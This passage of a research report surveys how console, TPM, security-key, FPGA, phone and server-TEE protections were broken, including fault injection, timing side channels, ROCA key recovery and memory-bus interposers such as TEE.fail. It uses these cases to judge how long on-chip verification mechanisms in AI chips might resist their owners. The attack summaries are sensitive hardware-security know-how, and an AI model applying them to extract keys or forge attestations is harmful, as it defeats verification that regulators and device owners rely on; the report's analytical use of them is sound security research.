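| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | homebrew, removing the phone network's lock |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | homebrew |

Steil said that, except with the PlayStation 2, hackers had broken these devices to run their own software, and piracy was a side effect. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years, seemingly because it ran Linux from the start. Counting from when Sony removed Linux support, it lasted about as long as the Xbox 360, which had comparable security.

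Steil had made an early version of this argument in 2005. Microsoft used a single lock to keep out Linux users, homebrew authors and pirates, which gave three groups with little else in common a reason to work together. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so it had fewer people to keep out. Domke and Steil (2009) again urged makers to open their consoles.

The argument is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it appears. It gives one month for the Wii, but bushing's team needed about a year to run its own software on the console. The shorter figure probably refers to chips that made the disc drive accept copied games. Hackers were selling these chips almost from the console's launch. If so, the motive for the first break was piracy, not "Linux" as the table has it.

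The PlayStation 3 is also a less clear example than Steil suggested. Hotz attacked it after Sony had left Linux out of the slim model, but before Sony removed it from consoles people already owned. Linux support may have kept many hackers content, but according to student slides from the University of Arizona, Hotz got in through OtherOS, the feature that provided it.

Steil acknowledged that correlation is not causation. His earlier post, *Playstation 3 Hacking*, used most of the same data to show that better-protected devices took longer to break. That pattern is also imperfect, since the GameCube had little more than an encrypted start-up program but lasted as long as the Xbox 360.

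It's unclear how the homebrew motive would carry over to AI chips. An owner who can already run any program on a chip has less reason to resent an on-chip mechanism than a console owner who wants to run Linux, so hobbyists might take little interest. Smugglers and governments would have other motives and would be less likely to present their work publicly.

### Nintendo Switch

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017. In April 2018, hackers including fail0verflow published a bypass that exploited a mistake in the permanent start-up code of the console's main chip, which Nvidia designed. The attack required physical access to the console. Nintendo could not correct the code in consoles it had already sold, and owners used the flaw to run Linux, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*. Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, used the Switch as an example of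 what people with little or no funding can do to a device they hold.

### Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. Tony Chen, one of the engineers behind its security, explained the design publicly in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019). He observed that hackers had modified every earlier console to play copied games, but that the Xbox One had gone nearly six years without anyone managing to use it for piracy or cheating.

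3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's notes on one of Chen's talks, describes the starting assumptions. The designers treated the console's owner as the attacker and trusted only the main processor chip. They assumed that the owner could read or alter everything outside the chip, including the memory and the hard drive, and could connect equipment to every pin. They aimed only to make an attack cost more than the price of ten games, about $600, and did not plan for attackers willing to spend thousands of dollars on chipmakers' tools.

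A $600 limit makes sense against piracy, because someone who spends more than that to copy games might as well buy them. The limit would be far too low for an AI chip that costs many times as much as a console, because the chip's owner could easily afford the tools that Microsoft disregarded.

Microsoft also tried to limit the damage from any single break. The Xbox One made each key available only at the stage of start-up that needed it. According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), each layer of software had its own protection, and the keys changed between versions. Someone who broke one version could not use what they obtained to decrypt or run later ones.

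The start-up program in the chip's security processor was the exception, because Microsoft could not change it after manufacture. The designers kept it to about 19 kilobytes of code and protected it with two kinds of signature, random delays to disrupt the timing of fault injection, and no usable debugging ports. These details come from Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

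In March 2026, twelve years and four months after launch, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack on that program. He used fault injection, briefly disturbing the chip's power supply twice during start-up. Finding the right timing took an enormous number of automated restarts, and he had to build his own instruments to follow what the chip was doing. Once he had the timing, each disturbance worked about once in a hundred tries, so both worked together about once in ten thousand. Published accounts of the attack don't include its cost.

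The attack is a bypass that makes extraction possible. Whoever controls the start-up program can run any software on the console and decrypt its firmware and games. Gaasedelen calls the flaw unpatchable because it is in the silicon (Schneier on Security, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, 2026).

Pure Xbox reported that the attack works only on the 2013 Xbox One, not the later One S or One X, and requires several hardware modifications. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) had already listed protection against this kind of fault among the Xbox One X's features. TechSpot expected little harm to Microsoft because newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One, but it mentioned speculation that somebody might build a chip to automate the attack.

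### Why the Xbox One lasted so long

Some people think the console's security lasted so long because few people wanted to break it. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the console had an official developer mode, which let owners install homebrew, and that pirates and cheats could use a PC instead. Forum comments are weak evidence, but a lack of interest would follow from Steil's argument.

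A comparison with the PlayStation 4, released in the same month, doesn't settle the matter, because hackers had both more reason to attack that console and an easier time doing so. Sony offered no equivalent of the developer mode, and by 2016 fail0verflow was explaining how to take control of the console. marcan42 (2016) pointed out in *Console Hacking 2016* that the PlayStation 4 had no hypervisor and that attackers could ignore its security processor.

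Gaasedelen's attack is better evidence that the Xbox One's design made a difference. He needed custom instruments and a huge number of restarts, and his method still worked on only one model. If the console had gone unbroken only because nobody tried, a serious attempt should have succeeded quickly.

However, he used a kind of attack that hackers had already used on the Xbox 360 in 2011. A team with more money and a stronger motive could probably have broken the Xbox One years earlier. Nobody knows how many people tried, or whether anyone succeeded and kept quiet. According to 3mdeb's notes, Chen described a group that bought several Xboxes, stripped a chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its protection. The notes don't make clear which model the group attacked.

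Both explanations are probably partly right, but the evidence can't show how much each contributed. It took twelve years for someone to publish a hardware break of a console that few people needed to break. A well-funded owner of AI chips would have more reason to attempt a break and less reason to publish it, so the twelve-year figure is a poor guide to how long a similar design would protect an AI chip.

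### PlayStation 5

Sony released the PlayStation 5 in November 2020, and what appeared to be the keys built into its main chip turned up online a little over five years later, around 31 December 2025. According to TechSpot, BrutalSam_, a figure in the console-hacking scene, posted information about the keys on X, but the post soon disappeared. Another figure in the scene, Shadzey1, then backed up the claim. Within days the keys were circulating on a wiki for PlayStation 5 developers and on the message board 4chan.

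The console uses these keys at the start of its boot process, before it loads the bootloader, which starts the operating system. Tom's Hardware explained that anyone who has the keys can try to decrypt the bootloader and study it for weaknesses. The keys alone don't let an owner install a modified operating system, because Sony's other protections remain in place. TechSpot wrote that the keys verify the bootloader's signature. Even if that is right, an attacker would still need either Sony's private key to forge a signature or a new way to bypass the check.

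In early January 2026, the evidence suggested that the leaked keys were genuine but did not confirm it. Tom's Hardware still called the leak alleged, and Sony had made no statement. Neither outlet reported how anyone had obtained the keys, what it had cost or whether it had involved an attack on the hardware. If the keys are genuine, somebody extracted them from a console or took them from Sony or a supplier. The keys were also shared across consoles, since both outlets treated the leak as a problem for consoles already in people's homes.

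TechSpot thought the leak could greatly speed up work on permanent modifications, but neither it nor Tom's Hardware reported that anyone had used the keys to modify a console. Sony can't change the keys in consoles it has already sold. It could put new keys in future chips, or recall millions of consoles and replace their circuit boards, though Tom's Hardware considered a recall unlikely.

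## 2008 to 2025: certified security chips, phones and programmable chips

Security chips do little except protect keys, whereas a console's main chip also has to run games. Makers of security chips usually pay independent laboratories to certify them. If certification were a good guide to how long keys stay secret, the keys in these chips should have stayed secret much longer than those in consoles.

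Of these, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the most similar to an on-chip mechanism. It is a security chip, or equivalent firmware, in almost all modern PCs. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) explains that the maker puts a secret key in each TPM at the factory, and that the TPM normally derives an attestation key from it.

### A TPM opened in six months

Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, broke a flagship TPM from Infineon, the largest TPM maker, and presented the work on 2 February 2010 in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*. In this invasive attack, he opened the chip, got past its protective wiring and tapped the unencrypted signals inside, according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software. The work took six months, and LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black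 Hat Conference* put the price of the microscope he used at around $70,000.

At the time, as many as 100 million PCs and servers contained a TPM, made by Infineon or another company. Tarnovsky expected his method to work on every Infineon chip with the same basic design, including chips in satellite receivers and the Xbox 360, but he wasn't sure it would work on other makers' TPMs.

Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it required great skill. "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer," an Infineon vice president said. The industry group that sets the TPM standard said it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, money and equipment.

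Infineon's argument is reasonable for a stolen laptop, since a thief would have to repeat the work on the next one. It is less reassuring if the attacker owns thousands of identical chips. The first break took Tarnovsky six months, but Kömmerling and Kuhn had found with pay-television cards that later breaks usually took far less effort. Nobody published how much effort Tarnovsky would have needed to break a second Infineon TPM.

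### Keys that anyone could calculate

Seven years later, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a way to calculate private keys from many Infineon chips without touching them. The team named the flaw ROCA.

An RSA key starts from two large secret prime numbers, like the 3 and 11 behind the 33 in the earlier example. Infineon's software library didn't choose these primes freely. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that every prime had the form

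*p* = *u* × *M* + (65537ᵛ mod *M*)

where "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. The number *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, and is the same for all keys of similar length. Only *u* and *v* vary. The library's designers probably wanted to save time, because finding large primes at random is slow on a small chip.

Suppose, for example, that *M* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A large prime chosen at random can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. With the real values of *M*, the powers leave only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders, so a 256-bit prime from the library contained only 99 bits of randomness.

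The product of two of these primes also leaves one of the permitted remainders, so anyone could recognise a weak key from its public half in microseconds. The restriction also left so few possibilities that an existing mathematical method could recover the primes, and therefore the private key.

*Public disclosure*, from the university's security laboratory, CRoCS, gives the cost of breaking a key with rented computing time. It was $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, the most common length in 2017. The longer key needed about 141 years of a single processor's time, but a thousand processors sharing the work would finish in under two months.

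Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including passports, identity cards and TPMs. It had been in the library since 2012 or earlier, in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification. The researchers found the flaw without seeing the code, by noticing odd statistical patterns in a large collection of smartcard keys. The certifying laboratories could presumably have done the same.

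These chips generated their own keys, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend for AI chips. That is still good advice, but a mistake in the key generator affects every chip that uses it.

Estonia had to repair the damage nationwide. *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), by the state's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that about 800,000 identity cards were vulnerable, in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians used the cards to sign documents and reach some 1,500 government services online. Infineon had learned of the flaw in February 2017, but the researchers did not tell Estonia until 30 August.

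The authorities released a software update on 25 October and suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November. Cardholders could update from home or at a police service point. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reported that cardholders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, by the end of March 2018. The authorities then revoked almost 300,000 others. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

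This is probably the best example of a large-scale recovery from a key failure. It worked because cardholders wanted valid cards and the state knew who they were. Someone smuggling AI chips would have no reason to bring them in for renewal. Remote renewal also requires some other way to recognise a genuine device, because strangers might have calculated the old key and could use it to obtain a new one.

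### Keys that leaked through timing

Moghimi and colleagues found another remote weakness in 2019 by measuring how long TPMs took to sign. They tested dedicated chips from several makers and Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on a small processor inside Intel's chipsets.

The PlayStation 3's signatures revealed Sony's key because Sony used the same secret number, *m*, for every signature. The TPMs generated a new *m* each time, but two of the products signed slightly faster when *m* began with a run of zeros, so the signing time revealed part of *m*.

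One such signature narrows the possibilities for the private key without revealing it. If the first eight bits of *m* are zeros, the signature gives the attacker eight bits of information. About 32 such signatures therefore contain as much information as a 256-bit key, and known methods can find the key from slightly more. Because *m* starts with eight zeros in only about one signature in 256, the attacker has to collect thousands of signatures and keep the fast ones.

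Researchers extracted the key from Intel's TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 signatures. A dedicated chip from STMicroelectronics required just under 40,000 signatures. They also extracted a key from a server that used Intel's TPM, by timing 45,000 connections over a local network. None of these attacks required opening a device or buying special equipment.

The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate, and the requirements behind it explicitly covered timing attacks, which Paul Kocher had made famous in the 1990s. Intel told the researchers that its TPM contained an outdated version of Intel's own cryptographic library. Intel released a firmware update in November 2019, nine months after they reported the problem. STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected chip, which passed the researchers' tests in September.

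### Two security keys

A security key is a small device containing a secure chip that people plug into a computer or phone to prove their identity when they log in. The device makes a separate signing key for each account and has no command to export it.

Google began selling its Titan security key in July 2018 and said the chip inside could resist physical attempts to extract its secrets. At a conference that September, someone from the French security company NinjaLab asked a Google speaker whether his team had tested the Titan with the side-channel methods he had just recommended. The speaker gave no clear answer and handed out free samples of the key.

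In January 2021, two and a half years after the Titan's launch, Lomne and Roche (2021), in *A Side Journey to Titan*, extracted a key from the device by measuring its electromagnetic radiation. Because the Titan didn't let them choose or see its keys, they first practised on a smartcard that used the same cryptographic library from the chipmaker NXP and let them load their own keys. The attack on the Titan used 6,000 signatures and needed about ten hours with the device. Creative Collaboration's *Hackers can clone Google Titan 2FA keys using a side channel* (2021) put the cost of the equipment at up to $12,000.

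The extraction copied the key for one account on one device. Google had sealed the chip's firmware permanently at the factory, and Lomne and Roche advised users who might face such an attacker to switch to another product. They also noted that the login protocol has the device increase a counter each time it signs, so a website may notice a copy when the count goes out of order. This can protect an honest user from a thief, but it would do little against an owner who copied his own device's key, since he could keep the two counts consistent.

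NinjaLab next targeted the YubiKey 5, a popular series of security keys that Yubico launched in 2018 with an Infineon chip. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) reported a flaw that had been in Infineon's library for 14 years. Chips with the flaw had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of attack testing.

To calculate a signature, the chip must divide by the secret number *m*. In Infineon's library, the time the division took depended on *m*. The library disguised *m* first, but Roche got past the disguise. He measured the device for a few minutes, then needed about a day of computation, which he thought he could cut to less than an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, not counting a €30,000 instrument that he used but believed was unnecessary.

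The first break still took much skilled work. The project lasted two years with long pauses, and Roche gave it up in the summer of 2023 before returning to it in early 2024. Researchers had regarded this method of division as safe, and he found no earlier published attack on it. That may explain why so many evaluations missed the weakness, since laboratories with limited time mostly try attacks they know about.

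He extracted keys from a YubiKey and a smartcard and confirmed the same leak in two newer Infineon product lines, one of them a TPM. As far as he knew, every Infineon security chip running the library was vulnerable.

Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when NinjaLab reported the flaw on 19 April 2024, and it released the new firmware on 6 May. But owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so older keys stayed vulnerable. Infineon had a working patch by late July, though NinjaLab believed when it published the attack that the patched library had not yet passed certification. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) mentions that the security company NCC Group received a request in late 2024 to reproduce the attack.

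Tarnovsky defeated an Infineon chip's physical protection, but in the four later cases the weakness was in cryptographic software, and each flaw was in every product that used the same code. Keeping the code secret didn't prevent the attacks and probably kept others from finding the flaws sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI chips to use open-source security designs that many experts have examined, and warns that states may have to replace insecure AI chips.

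### Reading keys with light

A programmable chip, or FPGA, gets its circuit layout from a file that it loads when it starts. Companies encrypt the file to stop competitors from copying their designs, and store the decryption key in the chip. These chips are much larger than smartcard chips and often use far smaller transistors, which makes them a better comparison for AI chips.

Anderson advised the manufacturer Actel on the security of one such chip in 2001, and the design included defences against every attack his group knew about. Nobody had used light emissions against cryptography when Actel designed the chip. By about 2009, Anderson's colleague Sergei Skorobogatov could read its keys from the faint light that transistors give off when they switch. According to *Tamper Resistance*, reading the same chip invasively would have been tedious.

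In 2017, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues in Berlin used lasers to attack a newer chip, built with 28-nanometre technology, and captured the decrypted design as it passed through the chip (*On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*). They estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days to work out how the chip's security circuits functioned. The instruments are very expensive, but chipmakers routinely use them to diagnose faults, and outsiders can rent time on them.

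In 2018 Heiko Lohrke and colleagues extracted the key itself from a 20-nanometre Xilinx chip, and reported that they developed the attack in less than seven hours. The chip was switched off, with only a battery preserving the key, so its active defences couldn't respond.

The memory that held the key was much coarser than the rest of the chip, so a laser could distinguish its cells despite the small transistors elsewhere. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports that each cell measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres. The cells were probably this large because larger cells waste less battery power. A chip's advertised transistor size can therefore be a poor guide to how well it hides a key. AI chips have even smaller transistors, and it's unclear how well these methods would work on them.

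Optical attacks are not always necessary. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) describes earlier attacks on Xilinx's 7-Series chips as physical and mostly costly, then reports a full break of the encryption that needs no sophisticated equipment. The attack exploits a design flaw to make the chip reveal the decrypted file piece by piece. This is a bypass, because the attacker never learns the key. Xilinx could not patch the flaw because it is in the silicon.

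Attacks have generally become cheaper. *Tamper Resistance* reported in 2020 that Chinese companies would reverse-engineer a chip for 30 cents per logic gate, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard. Anderson suspected that the cost of cloning a card would fall through the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands. He advised engineers to assume, when designing systems, that someone can extract a chip's keys with some effort.

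### A bounty with a known starting date

It is usually impossible to tell how many people tried to break a device or when they began. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, came closer to running an experiment. On 8 August 2024, it released the RP2350, a controller chip that costs about a dollar, and offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret from the chip's permanent memory.

Nobody won in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025 it announced four successful entries and paid $20,000 for each. All four required physical access. Most used fault injection, and one team read the memory directly with laboratory equipment. Raspberry Pi corrected several of the weaknesses in a revised chip released in July 2025.

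The result gives a rough lower bound on how long a chip can resist attack. A cheap, uncertified chip with deliberate defences against fault injection lasted less than five months against people competing for $20,000, which is less than the usual price of one high-end AI chip. A better-protected chip would presumably last longer, but an owner with a large stock of AI chips could also offer attackers much more money. Baker and colleagues recommend similar hostile testing for proposed verification hardware. Raspberry Pi did this testing when the first version of its chip was already on sale.

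### Why iPhones seem to have held up

Phones are the best evidence that a mass-market product can become much harder to break. Hackers took 11 days to jailbreak the first iPhone, which means making it run unapproved software. By 2025, there was no public jailbreak for a recent iPhone with up-to-date software.

Apple puts a unique key in each iPhone's main chip, and the phone's software can use the key but not read it. According to *Tamper Resistance*, someone could perhaps read the key from an iPhone 5c with an electron microscope, but this would destroy the chip. The method would therefore be no use to anyone who needed the phone to keep working.

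The FBI said in March 2016 that it couldn't unlock the iPhone 5c of the gunman in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting without Apple's help. Skorobogatov had a working bypass by August. The phone slowed down and eventually locked after repeated wrong guesses at the PIN, but it stored the record of those guesses in a separate memory chip. By restoring that chip to an earlier state, he could keep guessing without learning the phone's key. The early payphone cards had a similar weakness.

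In September 2019 a hacker called axi0mX published Checkm8, a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones released from 2011 to 2017. Apple could not patch it. An attacker needed the phone in hand and had to repeat the attack after every restart. Apple's 2018 models didn't have the flaw, and as of 2025 nobody had published an equivalent for them or their successors.

Better engineering explains much of this. Apple designs both the chip and the software, updates the software often, and has added defences that force an attacker to combine several flaws. Each update can ruin months of the attacker's work. Owners may also have lost interest in jailbreaking as Apple added features that had once required it.

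Money also gave hackers a reason not to publish their discoveries. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. Anyone who published such a method would have given up that money and prompted Apple to fix the flaw. Companies continued to sell phone-unlocking services to police, and spyware sellers broke into fully updated iPhones. The lack of public jailbreaks therefore shows that attacks became scarce and expensive, but not that the phones were unbreakable. A lack of public attacks on AI chips would be even harder to interpret.

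### Android's leaked attestation keys

Android phones offer a direct precedent for what happens when attestation keys leak. An app, such as a banking app, can request an attestation that the phone's owner hasn't altered the system software. For years, phone makers installed the signing keys at the factory. Google didn't want apps to use those keys to track individual people, so it suggested in its rules that each key be shared among 100,000 phones of the same model.

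Some of the keys leaked, and hobbyists passed them around online and used them to make altered phones look untouched. Google added leaked keys to its public list of revoked keys as it found them. The hobbyists then looked for others, much as pay-television pirates had waited for the next update.

Each revocation also affected uncompromised phones that shared the key, so Google's longer-term remedy was to stop relying on attestation keys installed at the factory. Under the newer system, optional in Android 12 and required for new phones with Android 13, the phone generates its own keys and Google's servers certify them for a limited period. A copied key becomes useless when its certificate expires, unless the attacker can also imitate the phone well enough to get a new certificate.

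An AI-chip regulator could avoid some of Google's difficulty because it would want to identify individual chips, so it would have no privacy reason to share keys among them. But short-lived certificates would require each chip to contact a server regularly, which the chip's owner could refuse to allow.

### States and the makers' own keys

Published attacks mostly come from academics, hobbyists and security companies. Less is public about attacks by states. In March 2015 The Intercept reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that researchers working with the CIA had spent years trying to extract keys from Apple's chips and had presented their work at a secret annual conference.

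One target was a key that Apple put in every chip of the same model to protect its firmware. The researchers tried both side channels and invasive methods, but the documents didn't show whether they succeeded. Another presentation, from 2010, described using a side channel to extract private keys from TPMs, in the same year as Tarnovsky's talk and nine years before Moghimi and colleagues published their timing attack.

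A month before the Apple story, The Intercept reported that British and American intelligence had stolen SIM-card keys from Gemalto. Gemalto investigated and concluded that the agencies had probably broken into its office networks in 2010 and 2011, but denied that the break-ins could have led to a massive theft of keys. Snowden's documents and the company's account still differ on how many keys the agencies obtained.

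Baker and colleagues cite untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges facing verification on AI chips. A state that distrusted the manufacturer would have to worry about copied keys even if the chip had excellent tamper resistance.

Some chipmakers have promoted identifying each chip by tiny physical irregularities in its silicon instead of loading keys at the factory. *Tamper Resistance* points out that this wouldn't necessarily have helped Gemalto. If a maker records how each chip responds to a set of test inputs to recognise it later, a thief can steal those records instead of keys.

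## 2015 to 2026: trusted execution environments in server processors

A company that rents a server from a cloud provider normally has to trust the provider, whose staff can read the server's memory. Intel and AMD sell processors with trusted execution environments to reduce the need for that trust. The processor encrypts the customer's program and data in memory, and the customer checks the processor's attestation before sending the server anything secret.

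Trusted execution environments in server processors are the closest precedent for an on-chip mechanism. In both, the verifier relies on a signed statement from a machine controlled by someone who may want the statement to be false.

Intel released its first trusted execution environment, SGX, in 2015. SGX protects part of a program, in an area called an enclave. Later designs, including AMD's SEV-SNP (2021) and Intel's TDX (2023), protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.

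### The chain of keys

Intel's chain starts with a secret built into each processor at the factory. The processor combines this secret with the version numbers of its current firmware to derive a device key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel signs a certificate for that key. The PCK signs an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the statements that customers receive. SGX and TDX share this chain, so both depend on the single Intel enclave that handles the PCK, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues observed in *TEE.fail* (2026).

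In AMD's processors, a small security processor inside the main chip signs the attestations. Its signing key also comes from a secret unique to the chip and from the firmware versions. For cloud providers registered with AMD, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an alternative key that AMD certifies and that also identifies the provider.

The processor derives its key from a secret and its firmware versions, so a security update changes the key. If a thief has copied the key but not the secret, the vendor can recover without replacing the chip. It releases an update that fixes the flaw, and verifiers stop accepting the old version.

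Sakurai adds that the vendor knows either the key or the secret from which it is derived. A thief or a government could therefore target the vendor, much as British and American intelligence agencies targeted Gemalto for SIM-card keys.

### What the vendors exclude

The version of SGX that Intel sold in PCs encrypted memory differently on every write and could detect altered or outdated data. These protections took extra storage and time, and the protected area never exceeded 512 MB. Servers needed far more protected memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up some of these guarantees to raise the limit to 1 TB.

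On current Intel and AMD servers, the encrypted value depends only on the data, its address in memory and the encryption key, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If an address only ever holds "yes" or "no", someone watching the memory sees only two encrypted values there. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read that address every time it changes, without the encryption key.

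The server designs also don't guarantee freshness. When the processor reads data back, it can't detect whether the data is the latest version or an older one that it encrypted for the same address.

Intel and AMD exclude both gaps from what they promise, which is protection against an operator's hostile software but not against someone who attaches equipment to the memory. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* also puts some side channels out of scope. These exclusions suit a cloud, where the provider guards the building and has a reputation to lose, but not an AI chip whose owner is the party under scrutiny.

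### Stolen keys and slow repairs

In August 2018, almost three years after SGX went on sale, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, a side-channel attack that extracted SGX attestation keys using only software. To save time, a processor begins some operations before checking whether they are allowed. It discards the results of any that aren't, but the operations leave traces that another program can measure, and Foreshadow exploited these traces.

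At the time, Intel used an anonymous signature scheme for SGX attestations to protect users' privacy. A verifier could tell that a genuine Intel processor had signed an attestation, but not which one. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore pass off any number of fake machines as genuine, and a verifier couldn't easily trace them to the same source. Intel repaired the flaw by updating the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, and moved updated machines to new keys.

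In 2019, about two years after AMD launched its first EPYC server processors, Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert extracted attestation keys from them. They used a firmware flaw that AMD had already fixed, but the processors still accepted the older firmware, so an operator could reinstall it. The researchers concluded that no software update could prevent this. The Xbox 360 had used fuses to guard against this kind of downgrade more than a decade earlier.

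AMD meant SEV-SNP to solve this by including the firmware versions in the key. In August 2021, five months after SEV-SNP launched, Buhren and colleagues used fault injection to take over the security processor. The attack required physical access and worked on every EPYC generation then on the market. It gave them the secret behind the keys, so they could calculate a valid key for any firmware version, and an update could no longer shut them out. An attacker could also use a key extracted from one processor to deceive customers whose virtual machines ran on other servers.

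In June 2020, after Intel had repaired Foreshadow, Stephan van Schaik and colleagues published SGAxe, another software side-channel attack. It extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. To show how a copied key could be used, they set up a Twitter account that signed attestations for anyone who asked. Intel issued another update and replaced the keys again.

Updates take time to reach users, however. After Intel fixes a flaw, computer makers have to adapt the update to their own products, and owners have to install it. If verifiers rejected unpatched machines at once, they would lock out honest users who were still waiting. SGX.Fail, a 2022 paper by van Schaik and colleagues, examined the consequences for two products that relied on SGX, the disc-playing program PowerDVD and the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private. Neither had achieved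 the security it was meant to provide. The researchers extracted a master key that was shared by all the Secret Network's machines and could decrypt private transactions.

A regulator would face the same choice about how quickly to reject unpatched AI chips. If it gave slow customers more time to patch, a determined owner could leave a flawed chip unpatched and extract its key before the deadline.

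In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors checked the signatures on microcode updates. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, attributes the flaw to an insecure way of calculating the hash, the digital fingerprint that AMD signs. AMD had used a function that is safe for this purpose only if its key stays secret. Every affected chip contained the same key, which Google's researchers recognised as an example from a public US standard. Anyone with administrator access to a server could load microcode AMD had not approved and so undermine SEV-SNP. The flaw dated back to the first EPYC processors, released in 2017. AMD released updates to fix it.

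### Attacks on the memory wiring

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot, where it can observe or alter the traffic. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues used one to see which addresses an SGX program was reading. Chuang and colleagues, citing that work, put the equipment cost at around $170,000. Companies that relied on trusted execution environments often argued that such attacks required a well-equipped laboratory.

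In late 2024, researchers broke AMD's protection with only $10 of equipment, in an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded with fixes that check the memory when the server starts. Researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham then built an interposer that behaved normally during those checks and redirected memory addresses afterwards. They published the attack, called Battering RAM, on 30 September 2025. According to KU Leuven, the device cost less than €50. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reported that the attack could read any memory protected by SGX and defeat AMD's attestation on fully patched servers.

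A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap on the same day. Its interposer only observed the traffic, but that was enough to extract an attestation key from an Intel server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* put the cost at under $1,000 with second-hand electronics. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

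Both attacks were limited to servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. On 28 October 2025, the WireTap group published TEE.fail, which worked on the DDR5 memory in current servers. This attack also cost less than $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues wrote that hobbyists could build the interposer with simple soldering equipment. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an estimate of three minutes for the attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

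The drop from $170,000 to under $1,000 overstates how much cheaper the whole job became, because the lower figure covers equipment but not the researchers' skilled work. But the group published its designs, so later attackers can start from them.

The TEE.fail researchers extracted a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from an Intel server that had every security update installed and held Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate". With the PCK, they could approve their own attestation keys and use them to sign anything they wanted, without a trusted execution environment. In one test, they forged an attestation with nonsensical contents, and Intel's standard checks accepted it.

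The stolen PCK was a device key, specific to one processor, but many verifiers accepted any genuine Intel processor. For them, the theft was nearly as bad as the theft of a shared key. However, every attestation forged with the stolen PCK carries the same processor's identity, so a verifier might catch the forgery if it kept a list of known processors or noticed one processor apparently doing the work of hundreds.

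TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, because AMD's security processor keeps that key inside the chip. Intel's enclaves handle their keys in ordinary memory, where an interposer can observe the encrypted values. On AMD servers, TEE.fail instead extracted signing keys from a program running in a protected virtual machine. Some accounts, however, including the timeline by Unmitigated Risk, say it extracted attestation keys from both companies' systems.

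Blockchain networks were the most exposed. Many let anyone join with their own computer if it could present a valid attestation, so the people being checked had physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a network that handles millions of dollars in Ethereum transactions a month, could read confidential data and trade ahead of other users without detection. They also obtained the Secret Network's master key by extracting a key from a single participating machine. The SGX.Fail researchers had extracted the network's master key three years earlier.

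### An attestation from another computer's GPU

TEE.fail also affected systems that run AI on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Recent Nvidia GPUs have their own attestation keys, but the researchers did not extract any of them. They extracted the key of the server's Intel processor.

The researchers tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs in protected virtual machines. A customer of such a system receives one attestation for the processor and another for the GPU. The researchers forged the first with the key they had stolen. For the second, they used a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, and the system accepted it as their own. Two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation check while running without protection.

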